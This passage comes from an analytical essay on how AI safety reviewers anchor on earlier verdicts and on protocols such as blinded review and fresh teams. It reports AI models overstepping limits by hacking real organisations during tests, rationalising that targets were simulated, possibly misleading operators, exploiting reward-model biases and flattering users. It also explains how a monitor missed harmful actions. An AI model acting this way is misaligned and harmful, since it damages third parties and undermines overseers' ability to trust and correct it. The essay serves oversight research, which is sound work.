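METR may have reached a different conclusion partly because it had much more internal data this time than Jurkovic and colleagues, who described their October review of the misalignment section as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report. The different conclusion therefore doesn't prove that METR had been anchoring before and then stopped.

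Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the definition of "dramatic acceleration" that Anthropic's policy used from July. AI capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution must be a plausible cause. Anthropic had just stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the confidential version.

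The difference between "may imminently meet" and "has already met" is small enough that either a slight tendency to stay with the earlier verdict or an honest disagreement about how to measure the speed of research could account for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can see that the two organisations reached different conclusions, but not how far the evidence should have moved either of them.

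## AI models reassessed after incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models should have had only simulated targets, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet. Within six weeks the company published three verdicts on what had gone wrong, and it put more of the blame on the models in the later ones.

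### Three verdicts in six weeks

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and found three cases by the next day. Its first verdict, published on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), was that the cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so Anthropic thought the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise, "arguably reasonably".

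Some of the evidence in that announcement already counted against the milder label. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but this never made it stop. A false belief that the target was simulated can't explain this. Claude Mythos 5 had written that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself out of believing it was on the real internet. Anthropic reported both facts and admitted that Mythos 5 had behaved badly, but kept the label.

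Anthropic gave its second verdict on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It attributed the incidents to an operational failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September Anthropic went further and classified the models' behaviour as misalignment. It said it had relied too heavily in July on the models' statements about their beliefs because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

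Anchoring may have had little to do with the July verdict. The models had passed earlier safety reviews, which could have made an innocent explanation easier to accept, but haste and trust in the models' written reasoning are enough to explain the mistake. An operational failure is also less embarrassing for a developer than a misaligned model. The UK AI Security Institute was more careful about its own incident with Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), its researchers said in early August that they weren't yet sure to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test. Anthropic could have expressed similar uncertainty on 30 July.

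A reviewer who weighs evidence correctly shouldn't be able to predict whether the next revision will be up or down. Anthropic revised in the same direction both times, which could easily be chance with only two revisions. But most of the relevant evidence was in the transcripts from the start, and the main change was in how the company examined them. By September, its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after altering the evidence.

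One of these experiments undermined a reassuring part of the first verdict. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The company's position changed less than the labels suggest. In September it still believed the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The incidents required both the faulty set-up and the models' behaviour, so no evidence could settle which they were "closer" to. The label still matters because it influences whether a developer mainly repairs its test environments or changes how it trains its models.

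UK AISI's incident helps test the operational explanation, because the testers had deliberately connected the models to the internet. The institute's first report, published in August, covers 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the exercise in one of its 35 runs, compared with nine of 43 for Mythos 5. If the tasks were comparable and the runs independent, so large a difference would be unlikely by chance, which suggests that the model mattered. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* nevertheless described Anthropic's incidents as a problem with the supply of evaluations, since one outside partner had built all of the tests. That explains how those models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 behaved similarly in UK AISI's test.

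### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. The search relied on AI agents to find the relevant material, and it missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

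Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is a sensible but weak check. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The known incidents are also probably easier to find than any that remain, since Anthropic had already found them by other means.

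METR's involvement helped before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic had to gather the records for somebody else. Something similar may explain why the departing audit partners in China corrected more errors when a successor was about to see their work. But Anthropic's discovery could simply have been a by-product of collecting files.

The fourth incident also matters for the earlier verdicts because it happened before Anthropic's February report, which put the risk from Opus 4.6 at "very low", and nobody noticed it for about seven months. Anthropic considers it the least worrying of the four, partly because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task. It also involved an early version with its safeguards removed, which differs from the released model. But the February report and METR's review of it both relied to some extent on the absence of known trouble in public use, and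 the value of that evidence depends on whether anyone would have noticed trouble. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the attacks on their own.

In the earlier invented example, a seriously flawed model had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within a few weeks, so a clean record lowered the risk of a serious flaw from 5% to about 2.6%. If such a model were just as likely to cause an incident but people noticed only one in five, the same clean record would lower the risk only to about 4.5%.

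### Whether this was a new kind of misalignment

Anthropic concluded that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported about its models before, but were not a new kind of misalignment. It had already described milder forms of both problems. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found reasons to join a price-fixing scheme in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. In the new incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between copies of a model, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

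Anthropic's treatment of the incidents as cases of two known problems looks more like a fair reading than like anchoring, though a company that has already judged its models safe has an obvious reason to fit bad news into a familiar category. Anthropic had written about both problems before it knew of the incidents, and it named observations that would have counted as something new. It also changed its view of how much harm these problems could cause, and had cited the incidents when it raised its overall risk rating in August.

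The conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic had seen biased reasoning before but, by its own account, had not tracked it closely or measured it across training runs. If the problem was already familiar, the earlier reviews look worse, because the reviewers had a warning and underestimated it. "Biased reasoning" is also a broad category that could include much more dangerous behaviour.

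The claim about oversight is the weakest part of the argument, because it is still unclear how much Mythos 5 knew. When asked during reruns whether it might be doing real harm, the model admitted the possibility 13% of the time, but this rose to 27% when it was promised that the operators wouldn't read the answer. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed. Anthropic treats that evidence as inconclusive, which seems right. But if later work shows that the model understood the situation and misled its operators, the company would have to reconsider whether this was a problem it had already seen.

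### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic also tested how much the surrounding context had influenced the models' judgment. It took the results Mythos 5 had received from outside systems during the incident and showed each one separately to another copy of the model, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised incoming evidence as real only 1% of the time.

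The comparison exaggerates the effect because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original. In 27% of cases, the original hadn't considered the question. The internal research model is a fairer test because it had spent a long time trying to work out whether the internet was real. It took 31% of the evidence from that period as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the pieces one at a time took 66% that way.

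Some of the remaining gap could be reasonable, because the original models had read that they were in a simulation and the copies had not. Under Bayes' rule, that information should count once, in the starting odds. But Mythos 5 also used it to interpret new evidence. When security companies' scanners installed its software, for example, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. A reasoner who does this counts the original belief again with each new piece of evidence and may never find anything that contradicts it.

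A safety reviewer could make the same mistake by treating each bad result as a quirk of the test because the last report found the model safe. Rereading each result separately might show how many someone had explained away. But a single result can also mislead. Good simulations imitate real systems, so a realistic result isn't strong evidence by itself that the system is real. The copies would also have scored well if they tended to call everything real, since that was the right answer in these incidents. Ruling this out would require showing them results from a simulation too.

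The experiment tested models rather than human reviewers, so it is more directly relevant to AI judges, which do much of Anthropic's own checking. When the company ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor made much the same mistake as the people who wrote the July verdict. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. After the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

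In another case, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident largely because the model's written reasoning identified the harm. The monitor flagged nothing when it was given only the model's actions, so withholding context can also hide the most useful evidence.

### What outside investigators have found

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It doesn't seem to have published its findings as of early December 2026. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues can't replace those findings, because it was based only on Anthropic's risk report.

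UK AISI's investigation of its own incident is the closest thing to a second opinion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also concluded that the model had probably engaged in motivated reasoning. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues inserted into this summary up to 16 facts indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four facts, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs.

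The researchers had to correct the original summary before they began because it described real people as "personas". The model was working from a record that included its earlier conclusion but not the doubts that might have gone with it. A safety report that repeats only the previous report's verdict could have the same effect on its readers.

UK AISI's result looks worse for the model than Anthropic's. In Anthropic's reruns, one line stating plainly that the target was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from carrying out its original plan. In UK AISI's runs, the model continued in three of 25 even with an explicit instruction not to attack. The incidents were different, and the position of the warning may also have mattered. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the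 time when it came three turns earlier.

The two investigations weren't fully independent. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues write that the groups worked closely together and discussed their findings. They also used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to run the simulations and classify the results. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if neither group had seen the other's work, as with the pathologists who read in sequence. But Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test set-up, so its agreement that the model was also at fault is more credible than a statement in its own favour would be.

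*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports differing explanations for why newer models did better. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Anthropic suspects that better training explains much of the improvement in its own tests, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models did better because they recognised a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

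In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of action than UK AISI and designed its test to provoke them, so the two organisations' figures aren't directly comparable. But a reviewer who started from UK AISI's 0.3% would form a very different first impression of Mythos 5.1 from one who started from Anthropic's 33%.

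### Doubts that lost to good results

In 2025 OpenAI had to reverse its favourable verdict on an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update, released that April, made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. The company decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

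The trial results deserved little weight on this question because people tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in a popularity test. The testers' unease was vague, but it was at least evidence about how the model behaved. OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block future releases even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try updates early.

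The misleading results came from new tests of the new version, so this wasn't clearly anchoring. OpenAI also abandoned its verdict on the new version within days, which was relatively easy because millions of people could see the harm and the company could restore the previous version. In restoring it, OpenAI relied on its earlier verdict on that version.

In a related case, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises designed to teach the model appropriate limits and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs, and the scores were comparable to those of Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now fairly confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

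OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the version that people enjoyed using, and neither company's tests measured the problem that later appeared. OpenAI chose its version because the numbers were good, despite people's doubts. Anthropic accepted a slightly worse number because people preferred that version.

The comparison with Mythos Preview shows that an earlier model can be a misleading baseline. After the incidents, Anthropic built a test that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with higher scores worse. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. Earlier tests had missed this difference, so the two models had seemed similar. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5, which makes their apparently clean records less reassuring too.

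Anthropic reported that human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some warnings during training, which left faulty training tasks in use for longer. Automated monitors look for such tasks, including those a model can pass by cheating, and people then decide whether each warning is justified. The reviewers may have trusted tasks already in use, or they may have seen so many false alarms that they stopped expecting real ones. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss, which should help in either case but will create more work if most warnings are false.

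### Incidents at other developers

The OpenAI incident that had prompted Anthropic's search received an outside review sooner. About 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment and published its findings on 26 August, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI published its own technical report that month. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator thezvi (2026) thought OpenAI's report left most of the important questions unanswered and showed little reflection on the company's decisions, while METR's account was far more alarming. This is one reader's opinion, but an outside team has less reason to avoid questions about how a company made its decisions.

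METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Anthropic's reassessment depended on going back to the original transcripts, which works only if they are genuine.

The incidents have also changed what reviewers test for. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI checked whether the model would attack outsiders during a simulated hacking exercise. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues put the rate at 32%, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

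GPT-6 Astra also correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. A reviewer could reasonably wonder whether it would do the same to real people. But Mythos 5 had also claimed that its targets were simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

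## Blinded review, fresh teams and other protocols

The main purpose of a second safety review is to catch what the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% (20% of 20%). If the second reviewer always follows the first, both miss 20%, and the second review adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

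where p is the share that each reviewer misses alone and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

The last column of the table shows the chance that a model has a serious flaw after two clean reviews, assuming that the chance was 5% beforehand and that reviewers never raise false alarms.

| Correlation between errors | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Chance of a serious flaw after two clean reviews |
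|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20% | None | 1.0% |

A single clean review lowers the chance from 5% to 1.0%. A developer that treats two reviews as independent when their errors correlate at 0.5 will estimate the remaining risk at about a third of its true value.

Anchoring is only one reason why errors correlate across assessments. Two teams may also make the same errors because they run the same tests or lack the same documents. Gong and colleagues warn that switching evaluators doesn't guarantee independence, because evaluators can share blind spots, for example if they are AI models trained on the same data. Each reassessment protocol removes only some of these shared causes.

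### Hiding the earlier verdict

In a blinded reassessment, someone outside the review team prepares a file with the evidence but not the earlier verdict. The reviewers reach their own verdict before they learn the old one. This prevents them from anchoring on the old verdict and, as in the blind firearms checks, avoids any awkwardness about contradicting a colleague.

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) describes a simple form of blinded review. A language model sorts clinical documents into categories, and medical experts classify a random sample of the same documents. The experts don't know whether the model has already classified a document, so its answer can't influence theirs.

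Many evaluations don't report blinding. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024) covers 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models. Only 41 reported blinding their evaluators, and 20 used unblinded evaluators. Blinding in these studies meant hiding whether a person or a model had written an answer, which is easier than hiding a well-known safety verdict.

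A blinded review takes more work because it leads to more disagreements, as it did among the firearms examiners, and someone has to resolve them. It is also unclear how much blinding improves accuracy, since the pathologists who read slides separately were no more accurate than those who read in sequence. Blinded reviewers also miss whatever the earlier team understood about the evidence, so they should see the earlier report, but only after they have formed their own view.

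*Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses "blind" in a different sense. It describes a method that runs a model inside secure hardware, so that the evaluator never receives the model's parameters and the developer never sees the test questions. The evaluator may still know the earlier verdict, but the method makes it harder for a developer to train a model on a regular evaluator's tests. Such training also makes repeated reviews less informative.

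### What is hard to hide in an AI review

The model's identity is hard to hide from people who use it every day. They may recognise its style, and its abilities alone could narrow the possibilities to two or three models. Once they identify it, they also know part of the earlier verdict if the model is on public sale, because its developer judged it safe enough to release.

A developer's risk report is also hard to separate from its conclusion, because the whole document is written to support it. Deleting the words "very low" wouldn't help much, so someone would have to build a new file from the test results and transcripts. Reviewers would still need to ask questions. METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on over two dozen points during its review of Opus 4.6, and the people who answered already knew the company's conclusion. A go-between could pass on the questions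 and remove any opinions from the answers, but this would slow the review down.

Public news is a particular problem for blinding after an incident. Anthropic's announcement of its cybersecurity incidents also called them closer to operational failures, so anyone who had heard about the incidents had probably heard that description too. Some news is also evidence. METR gave weight to the weeks in which people had used Opus 4.6 without a major incident, and a file that omitted this to preserve blinding would have been less informative.

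It is more practical to hide the many small verdicts that the overall one depends on. A reviewer who knows that Anthropic rated a model's risk as low doesn't need to know whether an AI judge flagged a particular transcript. Similarly, the doctors who reclassified the RECORD cases knew the trial's published conclusion but not which drug each patient had taken. A review team could mix equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, ask people to classify them, and then ask the same people to guess which ones the judge had flagged. If the blinding worked, their guesses should be no more accurate than guesses based only on their own classifications.

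### What teams found without an earlier verdict

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well uninformed reviewers can investigate a model. They trained a model with the hidden objective of producing answers that would score highly with reward models, the automated graders used in training. The model first learned from invented documents that these graders had dozens of odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases, and it then also exploited others that it had only read about.

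Four teams then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and search its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

Three of the four teams in Marks and colleagues' auditing exercise succeeded, so a team can sometimes find a serious flaw without an earlier report to guide it. Four teams are too few to show how often, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had good reason to expect a flaw. A reviewer who has just read that a model's risk is very low may search less persistently, but Marks and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't include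 a sound model, which would have shown how often such teams raise false alarms.

The fourth team's failure suggests that access to evidence matters more than access to the old verdict, although one team's failure could have other causes. A blinded reassessment that hides the training data along with the old verdict might do more harm than good.

### Bringing in a fresh team

A fresh team has no earlier work to defend and no long relationship with the developer. But it needs time to learn the system, and it may overlook things that an experienced reviewer would notice.

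The formula for correlated errors suggests how much inexperience is acceptable in a second reviewer. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If the second is equally good but their errors correlate at 0.5, together they miss 12%. A newcomer who misses 40% of flaws, but independently of the first reviewer, brings that down to 8%. The newcomer could miss up to 60% and the pair would still miss no more than 12%. This advantage disappears if the newcomer reads the old report first and then repeats the old tests.

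*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors choose their own measures instead of just validating those the company selected. This would probably do more to reduce shared errors than only bringing in new staff. It also calls for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Shopping is a danger with fresh teams, because a developer that can replace its reviewer after a bad verdict can keep doing so until it gets a good one. Setting the date of each change of team in advance would prevent this, as the five-year limit does for American audit partners.

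The supply of qualified teams is limited but growing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. These organisations have different specialities, so they can't always replace one another. But a developer could alternate between two of them on the same question, so that each returns after the other has visited. The medical-device inspectors seemed to benefit when a colleague visited between their own inspections.

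### Recording a judgment first

Reviewers can also write down their own conclusion before they open the earlier report. They estimate the probability of a serious flaw, give their reasons, and hand this record to someone who keeps it unchanged. Then they read the earlier report, revise their conclusion if they wish, and explain every change.

The FBI adopted a similar rule for fingerprints after its examiners matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. The US Justice Department's inspector general found in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, using Mayfield's clear prints to find matching details in the blurred one. FBI examiners must now document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's, according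 to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US president's science advisers.

Recording a judgment before reading the earlier verdict makes that verdict's influence visible, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a serious flaw at 20%, reads that the last team called the risk very low, and lowers the estimate to 6%. The change may be justified if the old report described an experiment the reviewer hadn't known about. If the report contained no new facts, somebody should ask what caused the change.

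This requires little more than the time to write the first judgment. The main drawback is that people may become attached to what they have written, as the grant reviewers often seemed to be. A reviewer who was wrong at first might then resist a correct earlier verdict. But the disagreement would at least be on record for a third person to examine.

### Releasing context in stages

Forensic scientists have extended this idea to all the information that might sway an examiner. In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson and colleagues proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner starts with the evidence itself and records a judgment and their confidence in it. A case manager who knows the whole file then releases other relevant information step by step, and the examiner documents any change of mind.

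Reviewers reassessing an AI model could start with transcripts that don't name the model, then receive details of its training and safeguards, then the developer's argument, and finally the earlier verdict. If their estimate of the risk fell sharply after they read the developer's argument, they would know that the lower estimate depended on that argument and could check it more carefully.

Anthropic's incidents show why it helps to review the same evidence with and without context. One monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's harmful actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but in another incident the reasoning revealed the harm. A reviewer who judged the actions first and read the reasoning afterwards could have caught the harm in both cases.

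The procedure is slow, and it suits a fixed file better than an open investigation, where the context a case manager would withhold often shows the investigator what to look for next. The case manager can also pass on their own bias when deciding what is relevant. In a small organisation, the only person who knows enough to be the case manager may also be the one best qualified to do the review.

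### Asking reviewers to argue the opposite

A cheaper protocol asks reviewers to make the best case against the earlier verdict before signing a new one. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested this approach with German car experts in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. An experimenter brought in a used car, suggested either a high or a low value, and asked what it was worth. When the experts first had to explain why the suggested value might be wrong, the gap between estimates from the high-value and low-value groups shrank by about two thirds.

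The technique of asking for specific counterarguments came from the theory that people search for evidence that fits the anchor, but that theory has failed in later tests. The technique may still work for another reason, though the evidence for it is weaker than it once seemed. Warnings to AI judges have had mixed results, but telling a judge to ignore a score is different from asking for counterarguments.

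METR has gone beyond written counterarguments by having people try to defeat the safeguards on which a developer's verdict depends. A working attack is new evidence, so it is harder to dismiss than a clever objection. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

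Reviewers could also agree beforehand on what would prove the earlier verdict wrong. METR complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. If the company had set a limit before testing, a result that exceeded it would have been harder to explain away.

Assigning someone to argue against the earlier verdict introduces its own bias, because a person whose job is to find faults will usually find some. A developer that acted on all of them would delay safe models, so the argument works best as one contribution to a verdict that other people reach.

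### Comparing old and new versions without labels

When a model has changed, reviewers can test the old and new versions together. They give both the same tasks, shuffle the transcripts and remove the version labels, so nobody can grade the new version more leniently because the old one did well.

Scoring both versions at the same time also helps evaluators avoid mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the model. Suppose last year's AI judge found harmful behaviour in 4% of the old model's runs, and this year's judge finds it in 7% of the new model's. If this year's judge also finds it in 7% of the old runs, the judge has become stricter and the model may not have changed. Gong and colleagues recommend saving earlier versions so that evaluators can rescore them. They also recommend adding new tests while keeping some of the old ones, because a fixed set will gradually miss more of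 the ways new models fail.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) shows how researchers can check that such a comparison was blind. It compared new programs for designing materials with an older one, using 1,885 pairs. The researchers registered their three evaluations in advance and looked at no results until voting had ended. They then tested whether the rater's choices drifted over time, favoured one side of the screen or changed when the same pair appeared again, and found none of these problems. AI judges need the same checks because they often prefer an answer for its position.

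A blinded comparison of the old and new models requires keeping the old one available and roughly doubles the amount of testing. Testers may also easily guess which model is which if the new one is much more capable. More fundamentally, the comparison measures only the difference between the two models. If the old model had a flaw that everyone missed, a new model with the same flaw will look no worse, and the mistaken verdict will stand.

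### The case for reviewers who come back

All of these protocols give up some potentially valuable knowledge to gain independence. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its first evaluation of a Claude model in March 2023. METR also estimated how long a task Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 could each complete, and through this work it noticed that Opus 4.6 seemed to cheat more than its predecessor. A new team with results for only one model could not have seen that difference.

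Returning reviewers also don't need to collect everything again. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR reused material from its previous review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Even if a new team had known what to ask, it would have needed weeks to get the same answers.

A reviewer who reuses a developer's earlier answers can carry an old error into a new review. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR an answer about training pressure that the company later corrected. If METR had accepted the first answer and relied on it again the next year, both reviews would have contained the same mistake.

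Dividing the work could keep the benefits of both. Returning reviewers could gather and explain the evidence, while people who don't know the earlier verdict judge it. RECORD's re-adjudication separated the coordinators who assembled the files from the doctors who classified them. The people judging should be able to request more material and draw transcripts at random, because otherwise the returning reviewers could influence the result by choosing what to include.

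### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic moved strongly towards continuity on 15 October 2026, when it announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

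The terms of publication also improved. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March, Anthropic could veto the whole review, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can't block publication but can require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. In its first assessment under these terms, METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see from this list how much they are missing, but another team can't use it to check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly.

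Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, will miss dangers that arise earlier. The attack on Hugging Face, which came from such an earlier stage, supports this argument, and the blind audit suggests that deeper access helps reviewers find flaws. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself.

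Embedding reviewers in a company makes anchoring harder to avoid, however. Reviewers who work in its offices and talk to its staff every day will learn what the company believes about its models, often before they see the evidence, and will get to know the people whose work they assess. Ball and colleagues' results on medical-device plants suggest that reviews may become less informative as inspectors keep returning to the same site.

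A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) criticised METR's independence more generally in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which hosts some of them. A financial auditor with comparable ties might have to withdraw. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

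Gyges also points to METR's financial support. METR accepts free use of AI models, which is worth a great deal. It has also received ten million dollars from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along but admits having no proof.

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It also has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any it can't avoid. These rules answer the financial criticism better than the social one, because disclosing a friendship doesn't remove its influence. Gyges's most serious objection is probably that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid harsh verdicts, even if nobody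 mentions it. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold is some evidence against this, though METR still agreed that the overall risk had been low.

OpenAI's agreements give its four assessors less than this. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would be especially useful against anchoring, because a second team outside Anthropic could run them without relying on the first team's judgment.

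### Publishing reviews of the original and revised reports

METR's practice of publishing two reviews of the same report is another partial safeguard. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR advises readers to rely on the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

Without the first review, a developer could correct its weakest arguments after seeing the criticism, and readers would never learn that it had relied on them to reach its verdict. METR's list of removed issues shows what changed. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's case for the model's good intentions mainly considered one stage of training, although bad aims could also arise in others. It had also wanted the company to state more clearly, and in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

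METR wrote even the first of the paired reviews after reading Anthropic's conclusion and discussing the report with the company's staff for two weeks. The pair therefore shows how METR responded to the revisions. Unlike a judgment recorded in advance, it doesn't show how METR would have judged the evidence alone. METR sent the second review to Anthropic on 4 March, one day after receiving the revised report, and described its changes as mostly subtractive. A day is enough to check whether a company has fixed a list of faults, but hardly enough to look for new ones.

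METR could make the pair more informative with little extra work. Before opening the developer's report, one or two METR reviewers could write down their own estimate from METR's tests and the raw results. Readers could then compare three judgments.

### The experiment that is missing

No one has directly tested these protocols with people who review AI models for safety. In the basic experiment, each reviewer would get the same evidence file with a favourable earlier verdict, an unfavourable one or none. They would then decide whether to escalate the case, which means recommending that the developer hold the model back for further investigation.

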